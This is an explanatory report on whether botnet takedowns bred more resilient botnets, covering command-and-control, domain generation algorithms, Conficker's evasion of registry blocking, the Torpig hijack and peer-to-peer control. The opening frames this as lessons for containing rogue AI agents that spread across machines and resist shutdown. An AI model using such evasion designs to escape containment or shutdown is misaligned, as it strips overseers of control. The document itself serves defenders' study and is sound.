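# Did botnet takedowns breed more resilient botnets, and what this implies for containing rogue AI agents

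## Botnets, takedowns and three ways a takedown could produce resilience

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices (bots) that take orders from one operator, usually without their owners' knowledge. A bot can be a home computer, a company server, a phone or any other device with an internet connection and a software flaw. Since the late 2000s, police forces, software companies and security researchers have tried to break up the largest botnets by cutting them off from their operators. Such an attempt is called a takedown. Many botnets came back, some with designs that were harder to disrupt, and some security professionals concluded that takedowns were making the problem worse.

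Whether they were right also matters today for containing rogue AI agents, meaning AI agents that run and act without the permission of anyone entitled to control them. Such an agent could spread over many machines, as a botnet does, and whoever had to shut it down would want to know whether a failed attempt would make it harder to shut down.

### What a botnet earns and how orders reach it

Operators can make money from a botnet in many ways. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware delivery networks, lists data theft, bank fraud, ransomware, spam, cryptocurrency mining and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. Operators can also charge other criminals to install their software on the bots. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2014, published as *Taking Down Botnets* (2018), Joseph Demarest of the FBI said that ZeroAccess cost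 online advertisers $2.7 million a month and that GameOver Zeus had caused losses of more than $100 million. These figures are victims' losses, not operators' profits. Leslie Caldwell, who then ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, added that criminals sell and rent out whole botnets. A takedown that removes one supplier therefore leaves customers who still want botnets.

The servers and channels that carry an operator's orders are called command and control, or C2. *Botnet Communication Topologies* (Ollmann, 2009) distinguishes bots from ordinary malware by their ability to communicate with C2. Usually the bot initiates contact. Its code contains a domain name, and it looks up that name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to find the numeric address of the current server. It then connects to the server and collects any waiting order. If a hosting company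 shuts down the server, the operator can rent another and point the same name at it, and the bots will follow without any change to their code.

It is also a weakness, because whoever gains control of the name or the server can cut off every bot that depends on it. A peer-to-peer (P2P) botnet avoids this by having the bots pass orders to one another, with no central server. Other botnets keep the central server and add a backup, such as a domain generation algorithm (DGA). This code computes a new list of domain names, usually each day, and the bots check those names for orders if the usual one stops working.

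### What each kind of takedown leaves standing

The bluntest method is to cut off the company that hosts the C2 servers. In 2008 McColo, a Californian hosting provider that housed the servers of several botnets, lost its connection to the internet. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013), a study that proposed a way to plan and grade takedowns, reports that spam fell by two-thirds or more, then returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts. The bots were still infected and still contacting the same domain names. Seizing the servers also leaves the infected computers in place. According to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011), US Marshals took servers from five hosting providers in seven American cities to stop Rustock, which at one point sent nearly half of the world's spam.

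Defenders can seize the domain names instead, through a court order or with the help of the registrars that sell names and the registries that keep the master lists. They then usually point the names at a sinkhole, a server they control, so that the bots connect to it instead of the operator's server. The sinkhole sends the bots no commands but records which machines connect, so that internet providers can warn the owners. This works only while the defenders hold the names, which they can lose for non-technical reasons. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of some 600,000 machines, bribed a registrar to return their domains, as Nadji and colleagues recount. The machines also stay infected. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes the 2026 action against the Sality botnet as cutting machines off from new malware, with the longer job of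 finding and cleaning them only beginning.

A backup channel can undo a sinkhole. To find such channels in advance, Nadji and colleagues simulated takedowns in the laboratory. They ran each malware sample while their system either answered its domain lookups with a "no such name" message or broke its connections, first for a fixed time and then for twice as long. A sample that kept trying the same few addresses had no backup. If it tried some extra addresses, but no more of them in the longer run, it carried a fixed list. If the number kept growing with time, the sample was generating names or hunting for peers. The method classified 97% of 595 samples correctly, and 433 of those had no backup. That last figure is weak evidence about botnets in general, because the researchers had picked ten malware families whose behaviour they already knew.

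Cleaning goes further, because it removes the bots. In 2011 the FBI obtained a court order to replace the Coreflood botnet's C2 servers with its own, which then sent the malware a command to shut down. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that this freed 90% of the infected computers in the United States. The method is still in use. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that American authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers in November 2026 and seized domains. But a cleaned machine that still has the same unpatched flaw can be infected again, and the operator remains free to try.

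Defenders sometimes cannot simply switch off a botnet's servers. The DNSChanger gang had rerouted its victims' DNS lookups through its own servers, so shutting those down would have cut at least 600,000 computers off from the internet. In *Testimony of Paul Vixie*, Vixie (2014) describes how he built and ran the replacement servers that kept the victims online. Vixie, an engineer who had worked on the DNS for decades, appears later in this report as a critic.

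Only arrest removes the operator, but it is slow and leaves the code, the infected devices and the customers in place. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec told the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that a request for legal help from another country could take anywhere from six months to forever. *Takedowns* (Bambenek, 2015), a set of slides by a researcher who took part in several operations, still ranks an arrest above a takedown. In the researcher's experience, another crime family moved in even in the best outcomes, and in many cases the same people were back, sometimes within hours.

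A takedown is a partial disruption if it leaves the operator free, a control channel working or the devices open to infection. Few takedowns avoid all three. Manos Antonakakis, who co-wrote *Beheading Hydras*, led a 2014 USENIX session called *Revisiting Takedowns*. According to its announcement, only a handful of takedowns had been clear operational successes.

### The case against takedowns

In November 2013 Brian Foster, chief technology officer of the network-security company Damballa, criticized botnet takedowns in a series of blog posts. *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* (Lemos, 2013) reports that Foster believed criminals had rebuilt nearly every botnet. He blamed the defenders for failing to cooperate with one another, to study the malware closely enough to find all its backup channels, and to put the operators in jail. "We need to change the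 economics for the attacker," Foster said. He also suspected that marketing departments were behind some of the takedowns.

Lemos gives no tally to support "nearly every." Antonakakis, the chief scientist at Foster's own company, co-wrote *Beheading Hydras*. The paper came out the same month and found some takedowns effective and others not. Microsoft, which had disrupted seven botnets in three years, disagreed with Foster. Its lawyer Richard Boscovich conceded in Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) that it was not yet clear whether there were fewer botnets, but he pointed to the computers cleaned, the public warned and the working relationships built.

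Foster argues that takedowns did not last because they were badly done. This is different from claiming that they produced stronger botnets. If a botnet returns unchanged, the defenders have failed, but they have not made it more resilient.

An older and stronger accusation is that takedowns train criminals. In July 2006 the botnet researcher Gadi Evron told a mailing list of network engineers that removing C2 servers had mostly taught criminals their business, in a thread that opened with *mitigating botnet C&Cs has become useless* (Evron, 2006). Vixie replied that the work had negative value. *Creating Antibiotic-Resistant 'Superbots'* (Higgins, 2007) summarises the essay in which he explained why. He compared defenders who knock out botnets for quick relief to doctors who overprescribe antibiotics, because the botnets that survive are tougher. "Annoying botnet handlers educates them,"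 Vixie wrote. He wanted defenders to watch the operators undisturbed until the police were ready to raid them. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and botnet servers, made a similar point when it noted the return of the Latrodectus malware in the second half of 2025, recalling an old saying in the field that takedowns without arrests merely make criminals smarter.

Botnets may have become more resilient for two reasons other than takedowns. *Is it worth shutting down botnet controllers?* (2006), a blog post written in immediate reply to Evron and Vixie, argued that operators compete with each other, so they would keep innovating without takedowns, only more slowly. It added that nobody gives up antibiotics because resistant bacteria exist. Vixie himself gave the other reason. By 2014 he had worked on major takedowns and supported them when many parties cooperated, though he thought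 attacking the underlying software flaws would achieve more. When the Senate Judiciary Committee asked him about the causes of the problem, he answered that botnets had become stronger because computers and networks had. That explains well why botnets can do more damage, but it leaves open the design question of why an operator would give up a central server.

### Selection, operator learning and displacement

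The antibiotic comparison conflates two processes, selection and operator learning. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones, so the mix changes even though no single bacterium does. Selection among botnets likewise changes the mix because weaker designs are easier to remove, even if nobody redesigns anything. Vixie's phrase about educating operators describes operator learning, in which an operator redesigns a botnet in response to a takedown of that botnet or another one.

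Selection is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 botnets, 90 with central control and 10 P2P, and a wave of takedowns removes 60% of the centrally controlled botnets and 10% of the P2P ones.

| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised botnets | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| P2P botnets | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| P2P share | 10% | | 20% |

The P2P share has doubled, so an analyst who looked only at the survivors would correctly report that botnets were becoming more resilient. But there are now fewer botnets of every kind, including P2P.

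The P2P share rises as the total falls because takedowns remove both kinds of botnet but P2P botnets survive at a higher rate. If a fraction *s*ₚ of the P2P botnets and a fraction *s*꜀ of the centralised ones survive each wave, the ratio of P2P to centralised botnets is multiplied by *s*ₚ/*s*꜀, which here is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A second wave with the same success rates would raise the P2P share to 36% and reduce the total to 22 or 23. Further waves at the same rates would leave very few botnets, almost all of them P2P.

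The worrying outcome would be a larger number of resilient botnets than before the takedowns, and that requires new botnets to replace those removed. Selection alone only changes the mix within a smaller population. Suppose 55 new botnets replace those removed. If their operators choose designs in the old proportion of nine to one, the P2P total comes to about 14 or 15 in every 100, slightly more than the original 10. If they copy the mix they see among the survivors, it comes to 20. These figures don't account for the number of bots in each botnet, and nine large survivors could do more harm than the original hundred botnets.

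Learning can be traced by comparing a particular botnet's code before and after a takedown. There is also good testimony that operators learn. In June 2014 Krebs on Security (2014) interviewed two anonymous experts who had just helped to hijack GameOver Zeus, and asked them about the criticism that criminals learn from takedowns and "build a better mousetrap". One of them agreed that they had seen this happen. He said the operators had studied earlier attacks and the research published about them, and had hardened the botnet. But he also said that the operators had overreacted in places and added features that the defenders later turned against them. Redesigning a botnet in response to a takedown therefore does not always improve it.

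Displacement is the move of the same activity to other hosts, tools or groups after a takedown. The 2006 blog post presents this as an expected and fairly welcome result: if most criminals take the easiest path, resistance in one place pushes them to places where nobody resists. That is a success for the defender of a single network, but it may change nothing for the internet as a whole. The security firm FireEye told Dark Reading that the McColo shutdown had worked because the botnets concerned no longer sent any spam, whereas Nadji and colleagues saw spam return to normal as botnets found new hosts. These accounts conflict if FireEye's permanent reduction is meant to cover all spam, but they are compatible if particular botnets died while others kept sending it.

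Displacement makes the criminal business resilient without making any individual botnet more resilient. It can also contribute to selection if customers of a botnet that has been shut down start paying for one that is still running.

### Four tests of whether a takedown caused a design

Researchers cannot observe any of these processes directly, or compare the outcome with an internet where police left botnets alone. They can check the history of each botnet design.

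If a resilient design existed before the takedowns, they did not cause its invention, though they may have caused its spread. In 2007, before the large police operations, Dagon and four co-authors described P2P botnets as being in the first stages of development. They predicted a move towards P2P because central control offered defenders a single point of failure. Routine takedowns had already begun, however. In a 2006 message, Evron wrote of a few hundred new C2 servers a month and of defenders who had been removing them for years. The early date therefore rules out the large police operations as the cause of the invention, but not this routine work.

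A design that appears soon after a takedown is more likely to be a response to it than one that appears years later. But malware changes constantly, so some new feature will follow almost any takedown by chance. A very fast comeback suggests preparation, or a variant that was already running. Dark Reading reports that a strikingly similar network replaced the Kelihos.B botnet in less than a day, which is too little time to study the takedown, redesign the botnet and rebuild it.

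It matters more whether the new design counters the defenders' method. If they seized domain names and the next version no longer needs them, the link is plausible. A change that closes some other gap probably had another cause. Boscovich gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a good example of such a change in the Bamital botnet, which earned money by faking clicks on advertisements. Search companies had learned to recognise clicks made by a machine, so Bamital's programmers changed the code to make the computer's owner do the clicking, on advertisements hidden behind the visible page. This was operator learning, but it was a response to fraud detection rather than to a takedown.

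The last question is how much work the design required of the operator. A difficult design is better evidence of pressure than an easy one, which an operator might adopt anyway. Nadji and colleagues note that botnets which rely on DNS are much easier to build and manage than P2P ones, and when they examined 45 active botnets in 2013, they judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through DNS alone. After some five years of well-publicised takedowns, most operators in that sample had not protected themselves against the most common method. Evron had seen the same thing in 2006, and wrote that operators did not use P2P widely because they did not need it, and that the more complex a control system became, the easier it was to follow. The extra work also benefits defenders, because an operator who has to spend months on a sturdier control system, and then put up with its faults,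 has lost something to the takedown even if the new botnet survives.

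## Generated domain names and the fight over Conficker

A botnet that uses a domain generation algorithm (DGA) can survive the seizure of a domain name because its bots soon have others to try. Several botnets already used DGAs by 2008. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting that November, took the method further than any other, and Conficker's author rewrote the algorithm while defenders were blocking the names it generated. Both sides' moves are recorded almost week by week, so Conficker is a good case for studying whether an operator can learn from a takedown.

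### How bots and operator arrive at the same names

Most "random" numbers in a computer come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so bots that share a formula and a seed, usually the date, all compute the same list of domain names. The operator can compute the list too, without sending the bots any message.

Leder and Werner (2009) reverse-engineered Conficker's algorithm in *Know Your Enemy*. The bot first contacts a well-known website such as Google or Yahoo and reads the date from the reply, so it doesn't rely on the computer's own clock. It turns the date into a seed for the algorithm, which then picks a length for the name (8 to 11 letters in the first two versions), picks the letters one at a time, and adds a top-level domain (TLD) such as .com or .org. The bot repeats this until it has 250 names. It looks each one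 up, and if a server answers, it asks that server for an update.

The operator can compute next month's names today and needs to own only one of the names in use on any given day. Defenders who extract the domain generation algorithm (DGA) from a captured sample can compute the same list, but they have to deny the operator every name on it. *DGArchive* (Plohmann, 2015), a survey of DGA malware, gives this asymmetry as one reason for using a DGA, along with several unrelated to takedowns. Malware is harder to analyse with no address written in its code. A name that lasts only a day also has no time to acquire a bad reputation, so blocklists miss it. An operator who only wanted to evade blocklists had reason to adopt a DGA even if nobody ever seized a domain.

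Generated names also help defenders, because anyone can register a free name, and a defender who registers it first will have the bots connect to their server. The bots therefore need a way to tell the operator's server from a false one. Conficker's author used digital signatures, and the bots discarded any file that lacked one. Defenders who held Conficker's names could count the bots and lock the author out, but they could not send a shutdown command like the one the FBI later sent to Coreflood's bots.

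### DGAs before Conficker

Plohmann dates the earliest example to February 2006, when the Sality malware generated part of each domain name it looked up. A Verisign report of July 2007 on Torpig, which stole bank logins, listed names that look generated. In the same month somebody uploaded a sample of the Kraken spam bot to the scanning service VirusTotal, but Kraken's algorithm became public only in April 2008. Researchers described the algorithm of Srizbi, then the largest spam botnet, in November 2008. Srizbi's bots fell back on it after losing contact with their servers. They could not have received new code at that point, so the algorithm must have been in place before the servers went down.

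The large takedowns therefore did not cause the invention of DGAs, but smaller ones may have. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that operators used to give their bots a few dozen fixed domains and moved to many more as defenders got better at blocking them. That fits the routine removal of C2 servers that Gadi Evron described in 2006. But the history names no operator who switched for this reason, and the other motives Plohmann describes would explain the early DGAs about as well.

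### McColo and the return of Srizbi

The first big test of a DGA came when the Californian hosting company McColo was cut off from the internet on 11 November 2008. The two firms that connected it did this after the *Washington Post* showed them what McColo's customers were doing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) records that six major botnets lost their controllers. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel et al., 2009) reports that McColo was the main host for Srizbi's control servers. According to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, two more of the biggest spam botnets, Mega-D and Rustock, also used McColo.

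The security company Marshal8e6 measured a 70% fall in spam after the McColo shutdown. Clayton checked such figures against seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found that the fall was real, but that its apparent size depended on which filters a provider ran. One filter, which rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, had turned away as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown but only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blacklists of known senders also caught proportionately less. McColo's botnets had evidently been sending much of the spam that was easiest to stop.

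Spam recovered more slowly than it had fallen. In December, eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* put it at about 40% of its September level, double the volume in late November. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but by then the total volume had returned to its level before the shutdown. Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* explains part of the recovery. Mega-D's operators set up new servers and regained their bots, while botnets that had lost little in the shutdown seemed to have picked up customers. Cutwail and Kraken were both running strongly. This displacement required no new botnet design.

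Spamhaus also warned that the public could expect more malicious email and hacked websites, because gangs whose bots could look for orders only at McColo's addresses would have to infect many more computers with malware that looked elsewhere.

Estimates of the Srizbi botnet's size range from 315,000 bots, in a SecureWorks list now on the Sophos website, to more than 500,000, in iTnews' *Spam levels to rise as Srizbi botnet returns*, which credits them with up to 40% of the world's spam. When the bots could not reach McColo, they began trying generated domain names. The security firm FireEye had worked out the algorithm and registered several hundred of those names before the operators could. The names changed on a three-day cycle, as *A botnet with a contingency plan* explains, so FireEye had to keep buying new ones. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, until the money ran short.

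*Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) reported on 26 November that the bots had reached new control servers the day before. *Botnet Rises from the Ashes* (McNevin, 2008) places the servers in Estonia. The operators immediately began sending the bots new software.

Srizbi's fallback worked, but it did not save the botnet. According to eWeek, Srizbi was making only a small comeback when Microsoft stopped it with an update to its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a program that cleans infected Windows computers. A SecureWorks researcher told Computerworld that everyone had expected Srizbi to return, but that its operators and Rustock's had been far less successful than Mega-D's. Kraken also had a DGA, but its operators kept all their control servers with one legitimate hosting company, which shut them off on 18 December 2008. SecureWorks's list on the Sophos site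 recorded no Kraken spam after that date, though SecureWorks thought it too early to call the botnet dead.

If selection had been occurring, botnets with generated domain names should have survived the winter better than the others. These cases don't show that, but they can't rule it out either, because there are few of them and Srizbi's size drew more attention from defenders than a smaller botnet would have received. They do show that a generated name helps an operator only if it leads to a working server and the bots are still infected.

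### The Torpig hijack

Two months later a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara used a DGA to take a botnet away from its operators. Torpig's bots computed one name a week and tried it with .com, then .net, then .biz. If those failed, they tried a computed daily name, then a few fixed addresses. The group noticed that the operators did not register all their weekly names in advance, so it bought the .com and .net versions for the three weeks from 25 January 2009 and waited for the bots to connect (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009, *Your Botnet is My Botnet*).

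The operators already held the .biz versions, so the researchers had to stop the bots from moving down the list. That was easy because the bots did not check who ran a server. They stayed once the researchers' server sent the normal acknowledgement. A registrar suspended the .com name on 31 January after an abuse complaint, but the bots kept connecting through the .net name. About 182,800 infected computers sent almost 70 gigabytes of data, much of it stolen passwords.

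On 4 February the operators sent out a new version of Torpig with a changed algorithm, ending the researchers' ten days of control over the bots. The operators could do this because Mebroot, the separate program that had installed Torpig, had its own control channel, which the researchers had not interfered with. Stone-Gross and colleagues could not tell why the operators had waited so long.

The operators had learned in the simplest way, by changing the algorithm that the researchers had just exploited. They later seem to have redesigned Torpig's DGA more thoroughly. In 2009 the algorithm was completely deterministic, so anyone who knew the date could compute the names. By 2015 Plohmann classed Torpig as one of only two families, out of 40, whose names depend on the date but cannot be computed ahead of time. The other, Bedep, took its seed from foreign exchange rates, which nobody knows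 in advance. At some point between those dates, Torpig's operators had removed the property that allowed researchers to buy names three weeks early. The hijack is a likely cause, though the gap is long enough for others. The new design also makes things harder for the operators, who learn the names late too and have to race the defenders to register them.

### Conficker A and B

Conficker A, the first version, appeared on 21 November 2008. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. McColo had been offline for only ten days, and Srizbi's operators had not yet regained their bots, so Conficker's author had little time to learn from either case. Researchers already knew its techniques from other malware. Every three hours, each bot tried that day's 250 generated domain names, which were spread across five top-level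 domains.

Version B followed on 29 December. It also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, computed its own list of 250 domain names, and used eight top-level domains. Version A had fetched a file from an outside website to work out where computers were located. Researchers had cut off access to that file, so the author included a copy in version B.

At first, researchers registered the names by hand and paid for them. A small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account by a technologist at ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide. On 28 January 2009 the company asked ICANN for help with the fees. Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, also saw that one firm could not keep this up.

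The defenders' position improved when the registries joined them. At a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February, the registries behind .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names themselves, which removed the need to buy them, and ICANN later waived the fees. The Chinese registry also agreed to block its share, more readily than the others had expected. The defenders pointed the names they held at sinkholes and gathered the data at Georgia Tech, which rival companies accepted as neutral ground. On 12 February Microsoft announced the coalition, which became the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of those responsible. That day, the group held every name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

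### Conficker C

Four days later, researchers found a new variant. About 86% of its code matched version B, but the author had added a way to update bots without domain names. A much larger rewrite turned up at the end of February. The research institute SRI International and the Working Group call these two variants Conficker B++ and C, while Microsoft calls them C and D.

Version C computed 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, spread over about 110 TLDs, most of them belonging to individual countries, and would start using them on 1 April. Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000, chosen with a seed based on things like the computer's uptime, so no two bots could be expected to try the same 500. The author also added a P2P channel for bots to pass updates to one another. Version C blocked security companies' websites and disabled Windows's safe mode, which made it harder to remove.

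SRI's analysts, whom Piscitello quotes, called version C "a direct retort to the action of the Conficker Cabal", using the press's nickname for the Working Group. The evidence supports them, since the rewrite came within weeks of the organised blocking and its two main changes were aimed at that method. More names across more countries made the blocking harder to organise, and the P2P channel let the worm do without names altogether. The author may have begun some of this work before the organised blocking, but researchers had been registering names since December, so it would still have been a response to defenders.

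The move to 50,000 names was operator learning by a single author, who had studied the defence and rewritten the code. One member of the Working Group described it as "the natural Darwinian evolution of that battle", but "Darwinian" is the wrong word because the weaker versions, A and B, were still on millions of computers.

Conficker's author still had to get version C onto computers running older versions, and the Working Group's mistakes helped. Some machines upgraded on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March, members missed domain names they should have registered, and more machines upgraded. One member wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c." The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another, and puts the total number of upgraded computers at nearly a million.

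The group now had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 registries to cooperate. ICANN's staff contacted them and gave each a list of names to block. Some would not act without a court order, which was a serious obstacle because the list changed every day. Most cooperated, and 1 April passed without incident. The Rendon Group writes that all the names were successfully blocked that day, although it mentions a few registries that believed their national law did not allow them to block names.

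The author then bypassed the domain names by using the P2P channel, through which computers running version C began to receive version E on 7 April. Version E installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and a fake antivirus product that pressed users to pay for it. Version E was set to remove itself on 3 May. Some members of the Working Group had suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to take up their time while the author sent updates through the P2P channel, and the names had that effect whether or not the author intended it.

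### What 50,000 names cost each side

Suppose the operator owns *k* of the day's 50,000 names. Each bot tries 500 names, so it has a 1% chance of trying any particular one. The chance that it misses all *k* is close to 0.99ᵏ, so the operator reaches a share of about 1 − 0.99ᵏ of the bots. The prices below are based on $5 to $10 a name, the range Stone-Gross and colleagues gave for .com and .net in 2009.

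| Names the operator owns that day | Share of bots reached | Cost of the names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $5–10 |
| 10 | 10% | $50–100 |
| 69 | 50% | $345–690 |
| 100 | 63% | $500–1,000 |
| 300 | 95% | $1,500–3,000 |

These shares are upper limits. Leder and Werner found that bots wait 40 to 50 seconds between attempts, so trying 500 names takes about six hours. A computer that runs for only part of the day will not finish.

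An operator with little money can also reach about half the bots by registering one new name for each of 69 passes, because each bot makes a new selection on every pass. The names cost a few hundred dollars, spread over more than two months.

Buying all 50,000 names would have cost defenders $250,000 to $500,000 a day, which Stone-Gross and colleagues put at $91.3 million to $182.5 million a year. At the same prices, the 500 daily names of versions A and B would have cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year. Conficker's author had multiplied the defenders' costs by a hundred with a small change to the code. Stone-Gross and colleagues concluded that buying names could not work in the long run.

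But version C also had a drawback for its author. With versions A and B, one registered name could reach every bot that worked through its list, which is why the slips in March did so much damage. Version C's bots choose names at random, so a single missed name exposes only about 1% of them, and the defence can survive a few errors. However, defenders have far more names to cover, and the P2P channel largely cancels their advantage. If a million computers run version C, one name still reaches some 10,000 of them, and those can pass a signed update on to the rest.

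The defenders never paid anything like the market price, because the registries blocked the names instead of selling them. Blocking them still took work. Version C's names had only four to nine letters, and every day 150 to 200 of them matched existing websites, which somebody had to check before a registry acted. Older versions caused collisions too. In March the worm was due to contact a Southwest Airlines domain, and the airline avoided a flood of traffic by pointing the address at a Working Group sinkhole.

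Most of the people doing this were volunteers with other jobs. By late March their mailing list had at least 300 members, too many to make decisions, and several of those interviewed later described burnout. Some country registries eventually announced they would stop blocking version C's names. Piscitello argues that blocking at the registries does not scale, because an author can always add more names and more TLDs, and each addition involves another organisation that may make a mistake or refuse.

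The defenders also learned from the fight. ICANN created a procedure for registries to get quick permission to depart from their contracts in an emergency, and it began collecting a security contact for every country's registry. Conficker's author had helped the defenders by writing the date of 1 April into the code, so they knew exactly how long they had.

### The Working Group's verdict

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group, nearly all of whom thought their effort had kept the author from controlling the botnet. Those who counted cleaning the infected machines as a goal described that part with phrases such as "absolute failure". One thought the task had been impossible from the beginning, and another wished the Working Group had started earlier and worked more closely with internet providers.

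Infection counts support the second judgement. A year after Conficker appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had version A or B. The range is wide because many computers can share one internet address, and one computer can use several. Microsoft had released a patch and a cleaning tool, but they did not reach people who never updated Windows. Version C, the most resilient version, shrank from more than a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

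The claim of success holds for versions A and B, since as far as anyone knows Conficker's author did not manage to send them anything after March. It does not hold for version C, because the author delivered version E to those machines a week after the blocking of their domain names began. No one knows how hard the author was trying. The Rendon Group suggests that publicity may have frightened the author off, and several interviewees believed that a determined operator would eventually have found a gap in the blocking. Some of the success credited to the defence may therefore have been due to the author losing interest.

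### What later operators copied

Generated names became common after Conficker. Ollmann wrote in *The new wave of 'undetectable' DGA threats* that they were fast becoming a standard feature of the kits criminals use to build malware, because they helped malware avoid blacklists and made domain seizures harder. Of the 40 malware families in Plohmann's survey, 25 appeared in 2013 or later.

Few of the other families generated domain names on Conficker's scale. Plohmann computed about 144 million names for all 40 families together, 125 million of them Conficker's. Conficker used 123 TLDs across its versions, while the next highest family used 43 and 15 families used only one. A single cooperative registry could have blocked all the names generated by any one of those 15. Many of the botnets could not have survived such a block, because 28 of the 40 families had no other way to find their servers.

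Conficker's author had shown that an operator can add a hundred TLDs with very little work. If registries had regularly blocked whole lists of generated names, many more operators would probably have done the same. Few did, which suggests that most never faced a defence like the Working Group's.

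## Peer-to-peer control: GameOver Zeus, Kelihos and Sality

Blocking domain names doesn't stop a botnet whose bots don't need them. Conficker's author escaped the blocking through a backup peer-to-peer (P2P) channel, and other operators made P2P their main way of delivering orders. To stop them, defenders had to corrupt each bot's stored list of other bots' addresses, a technique called peer-list poisoning.

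### How an order travels without a central server

Each bot in a P2P botnet stores a peer list, the internet addresses of some other bots. A new bot gets its first list from the malware itself. At regular intervals, it contacts the machines on its list to check that they still answer, ask for more addresses and collect any new orders. The operator only has to give an order to a few bots, and the others pick it up from their neighbours. *SoK: P2PWNED*, a 2013 study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, compared the main P2P botnets of the time and found that the interval between rounds of contact ranged from 30 seconds for Waledac to 40 minutes for Sality.

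Most bots can't pass orders on to a machine that contacts them, because home routers and company firewalls block connections opened from outside. Of the bots that Rossow and colleagues found by asking other bots for their lists, between 60% and 87% were blocked in this way. These bots can still open connections themselves, so they depend on the minority of machines that anyone on the internet can reach. The security company CrowdStrike calls these machines super peers in *Peer Pressure* (2026), its account of the operation against Sality.

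A defender who takes apart a captured bot can learn its protocol and join the network. To stop defenders from giving orders, most operators sign their own with a private key, as Conficker's author did. Every bot carries the matching public key and discards any order whose signature it can't verify.

Signatures can't protect the peer lists in the same way. The bots supply the addresses, and defenders would soon obtain a signing key stored on every bot. Checking each new peer would require a central authority that all bots accept, and operators choose P2P to avoid depending on anything central. Defenders therefore usually can't forge an order, but they can join the network and hand out false addresses.

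### P2P botnets before the large takedowns

P2P control is older than the takedowns that critics blame for it. The Slapper worm linked infected Linux web servers into a P2P network in September 2002. Rossow and colleagues date the Nugache botnet to the beginning of 2006, Storm to January 2007, and the P2P version of Sality to early 2008. The hosting company McColo lost its internet connection later, in November 2008.

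The routine removal of command servers that Gadi Evron described in 2006 could still have been a cause of the move to P2P. Nugache's early versions received commands through chat servers, which defenders were then removing by the hundred, and its operators moved to P2P over time. That sequence is consistent with pressure from takedowns, but nobody has shown that this was the operators' reason. Storm's history suggests a simpler reason, that P2P may have been easy to adopt. Its first version ran on Overnet, an existing file-sharing network, alongside ordinary users. Storm's operators did not have to build a P2P network, so their choice of one is only weak evidence that defenders had forced them into it.

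Takedowns may have done more to spread the design than to create it. Of the eight families in the 2013 study that used P2P as their main channel, five appeared after the McColo shutdown: Waledac, ZeroAccess, Kelihos, Miner and GameOver Zeus. But P2P was still unusual in 2013, when most of the botnets that Yacin Nadji and colleagues examined depended on the domain name system.

Some later P2P botnets protected their commands less well than earlier ones. Nugache, the oldest of the eight families, signed its commands with a 4,096-bit key, the longest that Rossow and colleagues found. Storm's operators did not sign their commands, and in December 2008 researchers demonstrated that anyone could make its bots run any program. Miner, which used its bots to mine Bitcoin, had neither encryption nor signatures when it appeared in August 2011, although defenders had been carrying out well-publicised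 takedowns for almost three years.

### What P2PWNED tested

To compare such different botnets, Rossow and colleagues described each one as a directed graph, in which every bot is a point and every entry in its peer list is an arrow to another point. There are three kinds of points: bots that others can contact, bots that can contact others but can't be contacted, and bots that are offline but still on another bot's list. The number of arrows leaving a bot is the length of its peer list, while the number arriving measures its popularity. Popular bots matter most for spreading orders.

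Attacks on the network are then changes to the arrows. Partitioning removes every arrow between two groups of bots, so nothing can pass between them. Sinkholing replaces arrows until every live bot points to a server run by the defenders and to no other bot it can reach. Defenders also have to stop the bots from finding each other again through a backup channel.

Defenders first need to find the bots. They can crawl the network by asking one bot for its list of peers, then asking the bots on that list for theirs, and so on, but a crawler can question only machines that accept connections. Defenders can instead use a sensor, a false peer that gets onto many bots' lists and records every bot that contacts it, including those behind firewalls.

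The researchers tried these methods on all eleven P2P botnets active in November 2012, which belonged to four families. They used sensors on seven, and every sensor found more addresses than the crawler. The difference was greatest for Sality. On the larger of its two networks, the crawler listed 22,351 addresses in a day and the sensor recorded 912,090. No botnet in the study could hide its members from a patient observer, although GameOver Zeus slowed the crawlers by blocking any address that sent too many requests.

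The Sality crawler got answers from 8,244 machines, fewer than 1% of the number of addresses the sensor recorded. The true number of super peers may have been higher, and addresses don't correspond exactly to machines, but the proportion shows how much of the network depended on a small part of it. A P2P botnet has no single server to seize, but a fairly small set of machines can be the only way to reach most of the others.

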